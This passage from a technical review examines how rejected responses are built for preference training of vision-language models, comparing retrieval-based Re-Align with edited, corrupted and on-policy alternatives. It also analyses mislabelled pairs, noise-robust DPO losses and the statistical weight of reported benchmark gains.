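| On-policy methods | The model in training answers several times, and a judge picks out a bad answer |

There is a reasonable argument for using corrupted images, although Xing and colleagues consider POVID and STIC too crude. When a VLM can't make out the picture, it has to guess from what such scenes usually contain, and those guesses are the hallucinations that training should remove. When it is given a clear photograph of another scene instead, it describes what is really in that scene.

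The direct evidence that retrieval gives better rejected responses is weak. With ordinary DPO, which leaves out the visual loss, LLaVA-v1.5-7B trained on Re-Align's data beat POVID's released model by 0.28 points on ScienceQA, 0.06 on TextVQA and 0.17 on the adversarial part of POPE. These differences are tiny, and POVID's model was also trained on different chosen responses. The comparison with STIC used the full rDPO loss, so it can't isolate the effect of the rejected responses.

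### Edited answers

In *VAPR*, Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2025) make rejected responses without using any image. They take correct answers from LLaVA's training data and have GPT-4o change the words that matter for the question. For example, "There are four planes visible in the image" becomes "There are six planes visible in the image". The resulting dataset, VaPR, has 30,000 pairs. Human reviewers checked a sample of 500 and found that 97% met the requirements.

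VaPR gives GPT-4o separate prompts for counting, color, position and other tasks, each specifying what kind of error to make. For some tasks, it also supplies a list of recent edits to discourage GPT-4o from repeating them. This gives VaPR more control than Re-Align, whose errors depend on which words GPT-4o mini masks and what the second photograph shows. VaPR can target positions and counts, which Re-Align's masks missed in the soccer example.

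Wadhawan and colleagues measure how similar the two responses in a pair are by counting the words that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one into the other. The average was 6 for VaPR, 30 for POVID and 62 for RLAIF-V, a dataset of model-generated answers. Re-Align's two long soccer descriptions differ by only 7 such edits. One example can't represent a whole dataset, but Re-Align's method of filling gaps should generally keep the number small.

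VaPR therefore shares Re-Align's advantage of leaving few clues in style and length. The models below are public releases of LLaVA-v1.5-7B trained on different preference data. NaturalBench pairs similar images and questions so that a model can't do well by guessing from the text.

| Preference data | LLaVA-Bench | MMStar | POPE | NaturalBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8 | 32.6 | 85.9 | 12.7 |
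| POVID | 70.1 | 33.3 | 86.0 | 13.1 |
| SIMA | 66.4 | 32.5 | 85.8 | 12.6 |
| RLAIF-V | 73.1 | 33.7 | 78.9 | 12.9 |
| VaPR | 76.2 | 34.7 | 85.4 | 14.5 |

VaPR is best on three of these four tests and slightly below the untrained model on POPE. As with Re-Align's baselines, the models differ in more than their rejected responses. But when Wadhawan and colleagues, as a control, trained the model only to imitate VaPR's chosen responses, its LLaVA-Bench score fell to 64.0, so the improvement depends on the contrast with the rejected responses. Running the same control on Re-Align would show how much of its gain comes from imitating GPT-4o mini.

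Editing also needs no image search, and an open model can replace GPT-4o. In a test with 10,000 pairs, models trained on edits by Qwen3-32B performed 99% as well as those trained on GPT-4o's edits. But unlike editing, retrieval automatically provides a second image that fits the wrong answer, which matters for symmetric losses.

Other experiments also favor small changes, though less clearly. When Xing and colleagues masked whole sentences instead of short segments, ScienceQA fell from 68.10 to 67.58 and TextVQA from 58.55 to 57.77, while the changes on POPE were slight and mixed. Yang and colleagues found a much larger effect. Their rate of false objects on Object HalBench was 12.5% with whole responses and 4.0% with pairs that diverge at a single sentence. But the second approach produces several pairs from each image, so the amount of data may explain part of the gap.

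### Answers that the model would never write

Preference data is on-policy if the model being trained wrote the responses, and off-policy otherwise. VaPR's data is off-policy. Re-Align's data is at least largely off-policy, because GPT-4o mini wrote most of the words in both responses, regardless of which model filled the gaps.

The case for on-policy data follows from the DPO loss. Suppose the model gives "A toilet brush" a probability of 0.30 and "A flamingo" a probability of 0.000001. Halving the first probability makes a common mistake half as frequent and frees 0.15 of probability for other answers, while halving the second has almost no effect on what users see. But the DPO loss depends on the ratio by which a probability changes, so both reduce it equally, from 0.693 to 0.659 with β at 0.1 and an unchanged chosen response.

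Any particular 100-word description is extremely unlikely, even one the model has just written, so a long response has to be judged by whether its words are much less likely, on average, than those the model normally uses. In the soccer description, LLaVA could easily write "boys" instead of "people" by mistake. It is much less likely to describe chairs as "parked" along a field, so training against that wording probably teaches it little.

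Wadhawan and colleagues examined this in actual preference data from POVID and VaPR. Before training, the reference model assigned similar likelihoods to the chosen responses in both datasets, but lower likelihoods to POVID's rejected responses than to VaPR's. During training on POVID, reward accuracy (the share of pairs where the chosen response has the higher implicit reward) quickly reached 100%. With VaPR, it rose more gradually and stayed below 100%.

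A large difference in starting probability doesn't lower the DPO loss by itself, because the loss subtracts the reference model's probabilities. The rapid rise therefore means that the model soon learned an easy way to tell POVID's chosen responses from its rejected ones. It most likely relied on their wording, which was enough for the reward models trained without images in *The Devil Is in the Details*. Once the model can tell the responses apart, the pairs have less influence on training.

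This experiment supports the argument but doesn't prove it, because POVID's rejected responses are both less likely and different in style, and either difference could have caused the problem. A cleaner test would compare likely and unlikely errors of the same length and style.

### The model's own mistakes

Using the model's own answers removes the mismatch but doesn't guarantee a useful pair. SIMA has a VLM write two answers to a question, one with its most likely words and one with some randomness, and then judge which is better. Wadhawan and colleagues found that the two answers were often nearly the same and that 20% of the pairs were exact duplicates. Identical answers give DPO no training signal, and reward accuracy stayed around 50%, no better than guessing. VaPR outperformed both SIMA and POVID by 4% to 6% on average, even though its responses are off-policy.

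On-policy data works better when an outside check finds the errors. Yang and colleagues compared methods on LLaVA-v1.5-7B, including their method, which uses the model's own sentences and an object detector.

| Method | Source of rejected responses | Object HalBench, responses with a false object (%) | AMBER, descriptions with a hallucination (%) | HallusionBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 52.7 | 35.5 | 46.9 |
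| POVID | GPT-4V | 33.4 | 28.7 | 46.6 |
| Re-Align | Retrieval | 36.2 | 26.8 | 47.6 |
| RLAIF-V | Model's own answers | 7.8 | 15.7 | 35.4 |
| HII-DPO | Model's own answers | 4.0 | 13.5 | 47.7 |

The difference on the first two benchmarks is too large to dismiss as noise, and it is the strongest sign that training against a model's own errors works better than training against errors from elsewhere. But HII-DPO's pairs, for example, specifically target false objects, which Object HalBench also measures, while Re-Align covers a wider range of errors. RLAIF-V did much worse than the untrained model on HallusionBench, so a model that describes fewer false objects doesn't always use the image better.

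The outside check is harder for reasoning tasks because a detector can't tell whether an explanation is sound. In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026) address this with a checklist for each question. They also call their method rDPO, but it does not use retrieval. They criticize pairs made by injecting errors or corrupting images because such pairs can differ from what the model in training writes.

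Each checklist item has a weight from 1 to 3, and a judge model marks the answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on each item. The score is the sum of each mark times its weight. In a hypothetical checklist for the screwdriver photograph, naming the tool might have a weight of 3, giving its position 2, and giving the color of its handle 1. "A toilet brush on the paper roll" would then score 2 out of 6, because only the position is right. The judge marks each answer three times, and the method uses the median mark for each item.

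The items are either essential or additional. A chosen response must earn full marks on every essential item, except that one may earn a half mark. A rejected response must fail at least one essential item or earn half marks on at least two. Their total scores must also differ by more than a set minimum, which excludes the near-duplicates that weakened SIMA.

Yu and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a newer and much stronger VLM than LLaVA-v1.5. They compared the checklists with outcome-based filtering, which sorts the model's answers more coarsely, using results such as whether the final answer is correct. AI2D and ChartQA test understanding of diagrams and charts, and M3CoT tests multi-step reasoning.

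| Training | AI2D | ChartQA | M3CoT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.10 | 82.32 | 77.00 | 81.14 |
| Model's own answers, outcome-based filtering | 78.53 | 75.48 | 73.45 | 75.82 |
| Model's own answers, checklist | 85.95 | 83.02 | 79.11 | 82.69 |

Both trained models learned from their own answers, so the comparison tests the filter, not whether on-policy data is better than off-policy data. Outcome-based filtering lowered the average by more than five points, which shows that on-policy data with a poor filter can be quite harmful. A response can misread a chart and still reach the correct answer, or it can be accurate except for its final answer. Preference pairs based only on the outcome may therefore reward or punish the wrong parts of a response.

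Re-Align could move closer to on-policy data while keeping retrieval. The model in training could write the original description, and a stronger model could correct its errors to produce the chosen response. The model in training would then fill the gaps from the similar photograph to produce the rejected response. Both responses would use wording that the model might generate itself, and the errors would still come from the similar photograph. The disadvantage is that each new model would need its own descriptions, corrections and completions.

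## What happens when a pair is noisy or mismatched?

Re-Align always uses GPT-4o mini's answer for the original image as the chosen response and the completion from the retrieved image as the rejected one. Nobody checks either text against either image, so some labels will be wrong. The harm depends on which loss uses the faulty part, because the text loss doesn't use the retrieved image and the visual loss doesn't use the rejected response. There seem to be no published measurements of how many retrieved pairs are mislabeled, but examples in Xing and colleagues' paper show how easily it can happen.

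### Four faults

| Fault | Through the text loss | Through the visual loss |
|---|---|---|
| The rejected response is true of the original image | A true answer becomes less likely | No direct effect |
| The chosen response is also true of the retrieved image | No direct effect | A true answer becomes less likely for the retrieved image |
| The chosen response is wrong about the original image | A false answer can become more likely | The false answer becomes tied to the original image |
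| The retrieved image is too different | The rejected response may be absurd, so there is little to learn | The model can separate the images without checking any details |

In a mislabelled answer pair, the rejected response is true of the original image. If a photograph shows a dog on a beach by the sea, "a dog on a beach" and "a dog by the sea" are both correct, and the pair is a tie. The text loss still makes the rejected answer less likely, so the model can learn only which phrasing GPT-4o mini happened to use.

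In a mislabelled image pair, the chosen response is equally true of the retrieved image. The visual loss then makes a correct description of an ordinary photograph less likely. To separate the two images, the model has to use something the description doesn't mention, such as the light or the camera angle. It may also assign lower probability to similar descriptions in general.

A wrong chosen response affects both losses. Suppose a photograph shows a boy playing soccer, GPT-4o mini's chosen response calls him a girl, and the rejected completion says "boy". The label is backwards, so the text loss trains the model to hallucinate. An error that both responses share, such as a wrong number of balls, mostly cancels in the text loss, but the visual loss still trains the model to link the false words to the original photograph. Adding mDPO's anchor term would make these problems worse, because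 it raises the probability of the whole chosen response.

Evidence on bad answers of this kind comes mainly from text-only models. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) calls low-quality answers pointwise noise. In an experiment with movie reviews, it mixed text from an untuned GPT-2-large into the supervised training data used before DPO. The resulting model did clearly worse after DPO. This is only indirect evidence about wrong chosen responses, since the bad text affected the reference model rather than the preference pairs.

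A retrieved image that is too different mostly wastes a record. The labels are right, but the model can fit them using an obvious difference, such as one picture showing a kitchen and the other a soccer field. More similar images avoid this problem but produce more mislabelled pairs, so better similarity search alone can't reduce both problems at once.

### The beach and the soccer game

In the paper's pipeline diagram, the question is where a man and his dog are. The chosen response places them on the beach near the ocean, "either jogging or walking along the shoreline, where the land meets the water". The completion gives the same location and has them "either walking or standing along the shoreline, where the ocean meets the beach".

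GPT-4o mini masked nine words, and four of them were different once the blanks were filled in. Two of the changes only rephrase what a shoreline is, and the other two together replace "jogging" with "standing". If the man and dog are walking, both responses are true. The label is right if they are jogging, but if they are standing still, the chosen response is the false one. These differences don't affect the answer to the question, which is the same in both responses.

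The image pair has the same problem. The only image the VLM had was the retrieved photograph, and it still filled in "man", "dog", "beach" and "ocean" unchanged. Unless the VLM guessed these words from the surrounding text, that photograph also shows a man and a dog on a beach, so the chosen response answers the question correctly for both pictures. The diagram doesn't show whether this completion passes the similarity test, so Re-Align may have discarded it and moved on to the next photograph, but it is still an odd example for a method that needs wrong answers.

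The soccer example is better because some of its changes are probably real errors, but others besides "grassy field" are doubtful. "Preparing for a kick" fits the chosen response, in which a girl is about to kick the ball, and the "two other boys" could actually be in the image.

The label for the whole pair is still right, because a description with false details is worse than one without them. But the text loss sums over all the words, so it also makes true words such as "grassy" less likely. A loss that gives extra weight to the changed words, like the segment term in CHiP, would penalize the true changes more heavily along with the false ones, so Re-Align's data would need cleaning before that term could be fully effective.

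### How similar the retrieved images are

The average CLIP similarity to the original photograph's description is 0.2780 for the original, 0.2382 for a retrieved photograph and 0.0688 for a random one. On a scale where the random photograph is 0 and the original is 1, the retrieved photograph is at 0.81.

Xing and colleagues take this as evidence that a retrieved image is a plausible but worse match for the chosen response. That conclusion requires the response to be less true of the retrieved image, which an average CLIP score can't establish. With a gap of 0.04, the retrieved image could contradict the response in one important detail, or it could fit every word and merely look a little less typical. The visual loss works as intended only in the first case.

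*Selective Vision is the Challenge for Visual Reasoning* (2024) builds multiple-choice questions about advertisements and cartoons, and for some of them it picks wrong answers that closely match the picture. It sets a CLIP similarity threshold of 0.24 to exclude statements that actually describe the picture, which gives a rough guide to when a match is too close. Re-Align's average for retrieved photographs is just below that threshold, so many individual records probably exceed it. The comparison is loose because the two projects may use different versions of CLIP, and short statements score differently from long descriptions. CLIP also accepts at most 77 tokens of text, so the later details of a long description, where two similar scenes are most likely to differ, may not have affected the score.

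In image search, a false negative is an image that matches the caption but is labeled as a mismatch. *EFSA* (2024), a study of caption-based image search, notes that a COCO caption can fit images in a related collection just as well. It concludes that the problem is "not ubiquitous" because its method still moved the designated image up the ranking. This is weak evidence, since a search method can improve even when many false negatives remain.

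Whether an image pair is mislabelled probably depends more on the length of the response than on the average similarity. A 108-word description that mentions a girl, some cars and two spare balls will seldom be true of a second photograph in every detail, but a short answer like "On the beach" is true of thousands of photographs. Re-Align's data includes both long descriptions and answers to simple questions, and mislabelled image pairs are most likely among the short answers.

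### What the similarity test can't detect

The 0.95 test compares the completion only with the chosen response. It uses neither photograph, so changing the threshold cannot make it check whether the completion is true.

A reworded but true completion can pass, as the beach example might, while one with a short but serious error can fail. *Analyzing and Improving Fine-Grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two chest X-ray answers that differ only in whether an opacity is in the left or the right lung. That word determines whether the answer is correct, but changing it would barely alter the embedding of a full report.

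Re-Align's test gives some protection against mislabelled image pairs. If a VLM given the second photograph restores nearly the whole chosen response, the response probably fits that photograph too, and Re-Align moves on to the next one. But the chosen response may still be true of the second photograph even when the VLM completes it differently.

### Changing the threshold

Xing and colleagues trained LLaVA-v1.5-7B with three thresholds. A lower threshold accepts only completions that differ more from the chosen response. POPE has an adversarial part, a part with random absent objects, and a "popular" part with objects that are common in general.

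| Benchmark | Before training | Threshold 0.85 | Threshold 0.90 | Threshold 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 66.02 | 67.04 | 67.75 | 68.10 |
| TextVQA | 58.18 | 57.31 | 57.68 | 58.55 |
| POPE, random | 88.14 | 88.96 | 88.83 | 88.65 |
| POPE, popular | 87.23 | 87.83 | 87.66 | 87.43 |
| POPE, adversarial | 85.10 | 85.06 | 84.93 | 85.16 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.85 raised the score on the random part of POPE from 88.65 to 88.96 and cut the TextVQA score from 58.55 to 57.31. Xing and colleagues conclude that a lower threshold gives a stronger preference signal, which reduces hallucination but also weakens general ability, and that 0.95 is the best compromise.

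The evidence for the loss on TextVQA is stronger than the evidence for the gain on POPE. Each part of POPE normally has about 3,000 questions, so 0.31 points is about nine answers. The TextVQA loss is about 60 answers out of 5,000, and it leaves the model below its score before training. Scores on the adversarial part of POPE, which is the hardest for a model that guesses from context, show no consistent trend.

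A stricter threshold should remove some ties, but it also has side effects. At 0.85, Re-Align has to go further down its list of ten photographs to find an acceptable completion, so the rejected images are less similar to the originals and the comparisons are easier. It also drops more records, because all ten completions may fail. If ties were doing serious harm at 0.95, we might expect the stricter thresholds to have helped more widely than they did. But the side effects may have hidden the improvement, so the ablation can't rule out that harm. Training on equal numbers of records, with the same retrieved images, would give a clearer answer.

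### Experiments with badly matched images

Two studies of damaged images come close to testing what happens when the image labels are wrong. In the CHiP experiments with LLaVA-1.6, Fu and colleagues changed only how they made the rejected image.

| Rejected image | Object HalBench, responses with a false object (%) | MMHalBench, responses with a hallucination (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (no visual loss) | 9.2 | 42.4 |
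| Noisy copy | 4.9 | 39.6 |
| Random crop | 5.8 | 40.6 |
| Rotated copy | 7.8 | 43.8 |
| Black image | 9.4 | 43.8 |
| Random photograph | 10.9 | 41.7 |

Rotating a photograph leaves almost any description of it true, so nearly all the image pairs in that run had a wrong label. The result was slightly better than using no visual loss on one benchmark and slightly worse on the other. The wrong labels may have done little harm because the model learned to lower the probability of any answer about a tilted picture, which doesn't matter when every test picture is upright. Retrieved photographs aren't tilted, so wrong labels on them would lower the probability of answers about ordinary photographs.

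A random photograph creates the opposite problem, a comparison that is correctly labelled but too easy. Using one did about as well as using no visual loss, with a difference of about five responses on Object HalBench and less than one on MMHalBench.

Fu and colleagues also varied the amount of noise and found the best result at a middle setting of 500 steps. They suggest that less noise leaves the two images so similar that the preference label is ambiguous, while more noise makes them too easy for the model to tell apart. They didn't test this explanation separately, but retrieval involves the same trade-off.

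FIRE-MPO, a method for medical images by Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues, controls exactly what differs within a pair. They take an answer from the model itself and edit only the phrases that determine whether it is medically correct. They then add noise to the region of the image that shows the relevant lesion or body part, which removes the evidence for those phrases. With HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, a medical VLM, they compared three ways of using the damaged image.

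| Training comparisons | Average over three medical benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Correct answer over wrong answer, original image | 69.34 |
| The same, plus correct answer with original image over correct answer with damaged image | 66.29 |
| The same, plus correct answer with original image over wrong answer with damaged image | 68.24 |
| The same, plus wrong answer over correct answer, damaged image | 69.72 |

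The second row adds the same kind of comparison as Re-Align's visual loss, which lowered the score by three points. So comparing one answer under two images doesn't always help, even when researchers know that the second image lacks the evidence. This result comes from one medical model whose loss counts only the edited phrases, so it may not hold for LLaVA.

They adopted the method in the last row, but its label is questionable. Once noise hides the lesion, the image supports neither answer, so preferring the wrong one is arbitrary. They argue that this preference discourages the model from committing to an answer without evidence, but the gain over the first row is only 0.38 points. The same comparison would make more sense in Re-Align, because the VLM wrote the rejected response while looking at the retrieved image. SymMPO uses this comparison as the second half of its symmetric loss.

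With the adopted method, the average score depended heavily on how the image was damaged. Adding noise to the whole image gave 68.37, cropping gave 61.67, and a black image gave 60.74. A crop can leave the lesion visible, and training then favors the wrong answer even though the image supports the right one. These reversed labels may explain part of cropping's lower score, but they can't explain all of it, because black images show no lesion and scored slightly lower.

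### Checking the answers against the images

The direct fix is to check whether each response is true of each image. A record suits rDPO if the chosen response is true of the original image and false of the retrieved one, and the rejected response is false of the original. A symmetric loss also requires the rejected response to be true of the retrieved image, or at least more accurate than the chosen response.

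A record that fails one check can still be useful. If the chosen response also fits the retrieved photograph, a developer can drop the record from the visual loss and keep it for the text loss. If the only problem is the rejected response, the developer can keep the record for the visual loss. If the chosen response is wrong, the developer needs to replace it or discard the whole record.

Long descriptions have to be checked one claim at a time. A check of all 108 words at once will nearly always fail for reasons unrelated to the changed words. In the soccer example, it makes more sense to list the six changes and ask about each one. The checking model will make mistakes too, and if GPT-4o mini checks its own answers, it may repeat the errors it made when writing them.

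Some checks don't need a VLM. The photographs in LLaVA-Instruct-150K come from COCO, where people have labelled objects from 80 categories, including cars, chairs and sports balls. A short program could compare the changed nouns in a record with the labels for both photographs. It would catch many object mentions that are false or accidentally true, but it couldn't tell whether a man is jogging or walking.

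An entailment check uses a text model to decide whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. It could show that "where the ocean meets the beach" means much the same as "where the land meets the water", but it is much less useful for confirming an error. "A few cars" and "a few chairs" don't contradict each other, since one photograph can contain both, so confirming the error requires looking at the picture.

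Checks on other datasets give some idea of how often problems occur. Human reviewers found that about 3% of a VaPR sample didn't meet the requirements, and the VLM check in IC-VCO removed about 9% of its samples. Neither figure is a good estimate for Re-Align, because those pairs came from deliberate edits, which give more control than retrieval. A small audit would be more informative. If a person examined 200 random records and found 40 bad ones, the true rate would probably be between 15% and 26%.

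### Losses that allow for wrong labels

Another approach leaves the data alone and changes the loss. Let ε be the share of pairs with a reversed label, and let L(y_w, y_l) be the DPO loss when the label favors y_w. Label smoothing, which also goes by the name conservative DPO, mixes in some of the opposite loss:

L_smooth = (1 − ε) L(y_w, y_l) + ε L(y_l, y_w)

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the opposite loss instead and rescale the result:

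L_robust = [ (1 − ε) L(y_w, y_l) − ε L(y_l, y_w) ] / (1 − 2ε)

Robust DPO is also called rDPO, but it is unrelated to Re-Align's loss of the same name. To see what the subtraction does, suppose 20% of the labels are reversed and the model already favors the better answer by a margin of 1. The loss is −log σ(1) = 0.313 on a correct label and −log σ(−1) = 1.313 on a reversed one.

| Loss, with ε = 0.2 | Correct label (80% of cases) | Reversed label (20% of cases) | Average |
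|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.313 | 1.313 | 0.513 |
| Label smoothing | 0.513 | 1.113 | 0.633 |
| Robust DPO | −0.020 | 1.647 | 0.313 |

For a correct label, the robust loss is (0.8 × 0.313 − 0.2 × 1.313) / 0.6 = −0.020. Its average over correct and reversed labels is 0.313, the same as DPO's loss on clean data. This holds for every margin, so with enough data, training on noisy labels should produce the same model as training on clean ones.

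When some labels are reversed, training results vary more, so training needs more data. The theoretical bound on the error in the trained model's parameters grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the fraction of labels reversed. At 20%, this factor is 1.67, and training needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² = 2.8 times as many pairs to reach the same accuracy. By this estimate, 11,000 pairs with 20% reversed labels are worth about 4,000 clean ones.

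Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested robust DPO on movie reviews with 40% of the labels reversed. A sentiment model gave the output of robust DPO an average score of 0.99, the same as for DPO on clean data. On the noisy data, ordinary DPO scored 0.88 and label smoothing scored 0.83. The researchers also trained Llama-2-7B on a dialogue dataset without adding noise, assuming an ε of 0.1. Robust DPO improved the win rate over the starting model by 51%, compared with 46% for DPO and 39% for label smoothing.

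### Ties need a different correction

Those results suggest using robust DPO, but they concern reversed labels, and most of Re-Align's faults are closer to ties. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) separates the two cases. It gives each pair a reliability w between 0 and 1, which enters the probability of the observed label linearly:

P(label) = w σ(m) + (1 − w) σ(−m)

Here m is the DPO margin. A reliability of 1 gives ordinary DPO, and 0 reverses the label. At 0.5, the probability is 0.5 whatever the margin, so the loss is constant and the pair has no effect on training, which is right for a beach photograph with two true answers.

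Robust DPO keeps pushing down the true answer in a mislabelled pair, however large the margin m gets. It adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to the weight σ(−m) that DPO gives each pair, so when ε is 0.2 the weight never falls below 0.33. For correctly labelled pairs, this constant push could also worsen the tendency of both responses to lose probability.

Label smoothing subtracts ε from the weight instead. With ε at 0.2, the weight reaches zero when σ(m) is 0.8, a margin of 1.39. Above that margin the weight is negative, so training reduces the margin. This limits the damage from a single tie, so label smoothing may suit retrieved pairs better than robust DPO, even though it performed worse in the tests with reversed labels. The same formula works for the visual loss, with m_v as the margin. Trying it requires changing one line of the training code.

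### Retrieval errors aren't random

The theory behind robust DPO assumes that every label has the same known chance of being reversed. But errors from retrieval should depend heavily on what the pair contains. They become more likely as the two photographs become more alike, and Re-Align starts its search with the most similar photograph. Common scenes with many similar photographs, such as soccer games and beaches, should therefore have more mislabelled pairs than unusual ones.

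Even if the errors were reversals, a single average rate would correct some pairs too little and others too much. Suppose the data contains equal numbers of common and unusual scenes, with 35% of the labels reversed for common scenes and 5% for unusual ones. The average is 20%. With ε set to 0.2, training with robust DPO would lead the model to give the better answer a 75% chance of winning for common scenes, even though that answer is always better. For unusual scenes, the average loss would be 1.25 times the loss on the right order minus 0.25 times the loss on the reverse order, which falls without limit as the margin grows.

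In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested how well the usual corrections work when the chance of an error varies between pairs. Their method, FA-DPO, estimates this chance, ε, separately for each pair from features such as the length of the answers. They reversed some of the labels in a text dataset, trained Llama-3.1-8B on it, and measured how often the model ranked clean test pairs correctly.

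| Method | Accuracy with 20% reversed (%) | Accuracy with 40% reversed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 73.89 | 64.96 |
| Label smoothing | 75.22 | 65.70 |
| Robust DPO | 73.96 | 63.99 |
| FA-DPO | 78.80 | 78.87 |

Robust DPO no longer has an advantage, and label smoothing is only slightly better than DPO. FA-DPO does far better, but the test favors it because Xu and colleagues used a logistic formula based on features of the pair to choose which labels to reverse, and FA-DPO estimates the errors with the same type of formula. They did make the task harder by letting FA-DPO use only the length features. Real errors might not follow any such formula.

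In other experiments, too, the standard corrections helped only up to a point. *CompassDPO* (2026) reversed up to 30% of the labels in a text safety dataset. Performance still fell noticeably with label smoothing and robust DPO, though more slowly than without them. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) also tested errors that favor shorter answers, and *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) tested reversal rates of up to 40%. All of these studies used text-only models. No published experiments seem to have injected wrong labels into retrieved image pairs, so nobody knows how many mislabelled pairs rDPO can tolerate.

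The direction of the errors also matters. When people choose between two equally good answers, their arbitrary choices go both ways and largely cancel over a large dataset. In Re-Align, GPT-4o mini's wording is always preferred in such ties, and the retrieved image is always rejected. These errors accumulate, so they consistently train the model to favor GPT-4o mini's phrasing and to be less confident in correct descriptions.

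In one case, the errors from noisy pairs can cancel, because Re-Align retrieves images from its own training set. Suppose photographs A and B are each other's nearest neighbors, and one sentence is the chosen response for both. Training on A's record makes the sentence more likely for A than for B, and training on B's record does the reverse. The visual margins are m and −m, and the sum of the two losses is lowest when m is zero, so the errors cancel. Exact cancellation will be rare, because real chosen responses will rarely match word for word and A's nearest neighbor often has a closer neighbor than A.

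A better correction for retrieved pairs would let the error rate depend on how similar the two photographs are. Following FA-DPO, a developer could set ε = σ(a + b × s), where s is the image similarity that Re-Align already computes, and fit a and b to a few hundred records that people have checked. Response length would be a sensible second feature, since short answers are more likely to be true of both images. For ties, ε should approach 0.5, where the pair has no effect on training under FA-DPO's loss.

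## How much does training on retrieved pairs improve a model?

Re-Align's own tests show gains on nearly every benchmark, but most are small. On POPE, training added between 2 and 69 correct answers out of about 3,000, depending on the model and the type of question. When Yang and colleagues compared Re-Align with their own method, they found a much larger drop in false objects in long descriptions, but also losses in general ability that the original paper doesn't show.

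### The training runs

Xing and colleagues trained each model for one epoch, or one pass through the preference data. Each of four GPUs processed one record at a time, and the weights changed after every eight rounds, so each update used 32 records. With 11,000 records, that makes at most about 340 updates. Training took from 30 minutes for LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B to 93 minutes for Janus-Pro-7B.

The training used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to each weight matrix. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, here with an inner dimension of 128. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a typical size in a 7-billion-parameter model, the correction has about 1 million adjustable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself.

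For comparison, they ran the released weights of several other methods on the same tests. These included POVID, SIMA, STIC and mDPO, as well as LLaVA-RLHF, which uses human preferences and a separate reward model, and CSR, in which the model scores its own answers over several rounds.

### POPE gains in numbers of questions

The paper reports POPE scores without naming the metric or the number of questions. The scores are almost certainly accuracies, because they match whole numbers of correct answers out of 2,910 questions on the random part and 3,000 on each of the other two, to within a hundredth of a point. The gains can therefore be converted into numbers of additional correct answers.

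| Model | Random: points (answers) | Popular: points (answers) | Adversarial: points (answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro-1B | +2.07 (60) | +2.30 (69) | +1.73 (52) |
| Janus-Pro-7B | +1.32 (38) | +1.07 (32) | +0.57 (17) |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | +0.51 (15) | +0.20 (6) | +0.06 (2) |
| LLaVA-v1.5-13B | +1.96 (57) | +1.67 (50) | +0.60 (18) |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | +1.72 (50) | +1.27 (38) | +0.60 (18) |
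| LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-7B | +0.42 (12) | +0.40 (12) | +0.27 (8) |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-13B | +0.55 (16) | +0.40 (12) | +0.17 (5) |

Mistral and Vicuna are the language models inside the two kinds of LLaVA-v1.6. Janus-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, can generate images as well as answer questions about them.

The paper reports gains of 1.30 and 0.74 for LLaVA-v1.5-13B on the popular and adversarial parts, but the gains over the untrained model calculated from its scores are 1.67 and 0.60. The reported figures are gains over the CSR model instead.

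Re-Align, which Xing and colleagues describe in their abstract as robust and scalable across model sizes, works at every size they tried, but the gains don't grow steadily with size. The 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-v1.5 gained far more than the 7-billion one, while the two Vicuna models gained about the same. Janus-Pro-1B gained more than the larger Janus-Pro, but it also had the lowest scores before training, so it had more errors to correct.

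On LLaVA-v1.5-7B, Re-Align scored higher than every competing method on all three parts of POPE, but none of those methods improved the model much. POVID, SIMA, CSR and mDPO all scored within about 0.3 points of the original model, and LLaVA-RLHF scored up to 3.4 points below it. POPE may be a poor test for telling these methods apart.

### How much could be chance?

A benchmark is a sample of the questions someone could have asked. With 3,000 questions and an accuracy near 87%, the standard error of one score is

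√(0.87 × 0.13 / 3,000) = 0.0061, or about 0.6 points

If the two models had answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference between them would be about 0.87 points. A gain would then need to be about 1.70 points to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Only five of the 21 gains in the table are that large, and three of those are for Janus-Pro-1B.

This is too strict, because both models answered the same questions. Most questions are easy for both or hard for both, so they don't help us tell which model is better. A paired test counts only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. For LLaVA-v1.5-7B on the random part, training could have fixed 25 answers and spoiled 10, a net gain of 15. If training were as likely to spoil an answer as to fix one, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. But 115 fixed answers and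 100 spoiled ones would give the same net gain, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 34% of the time. Xing and colleagues give only the totals, so we can't tell from the published numbers which case is closer.

For some results, the totals alone show whether a gain could pass a paired test. The net gain of two answers on the adversarial part can't pass. Even if training had changed only those two answers, there would be a 50% chance of both going the same way by luck. The gain of six on the popular part would pass only if training had made no correct answers wrong. LLaVA-v1.5-13B's gains of 57 and 50 would pass even if training had changed 600 answers on each part.

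All seven models improved on all three parts of POPE, and this consistency is stronger evidence than most of the individual gains. If training were equally likely to help or harm each model, the chance of all seven improving would be 1 in 128. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because every run used the same kind of training data and the same test photographs, so one lucky feature of either could have helped all seven. Still, the effect on POPE is probably real, though tiny for LLaVA-v1.5-7B.

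A paired test also can't show how much the result would vary if someone trained the model again with the records in a different order. The paper reports no repeated runs, though ten runs of LLaVA-v1.5-7B would take less than six hours on the same four GPUs.

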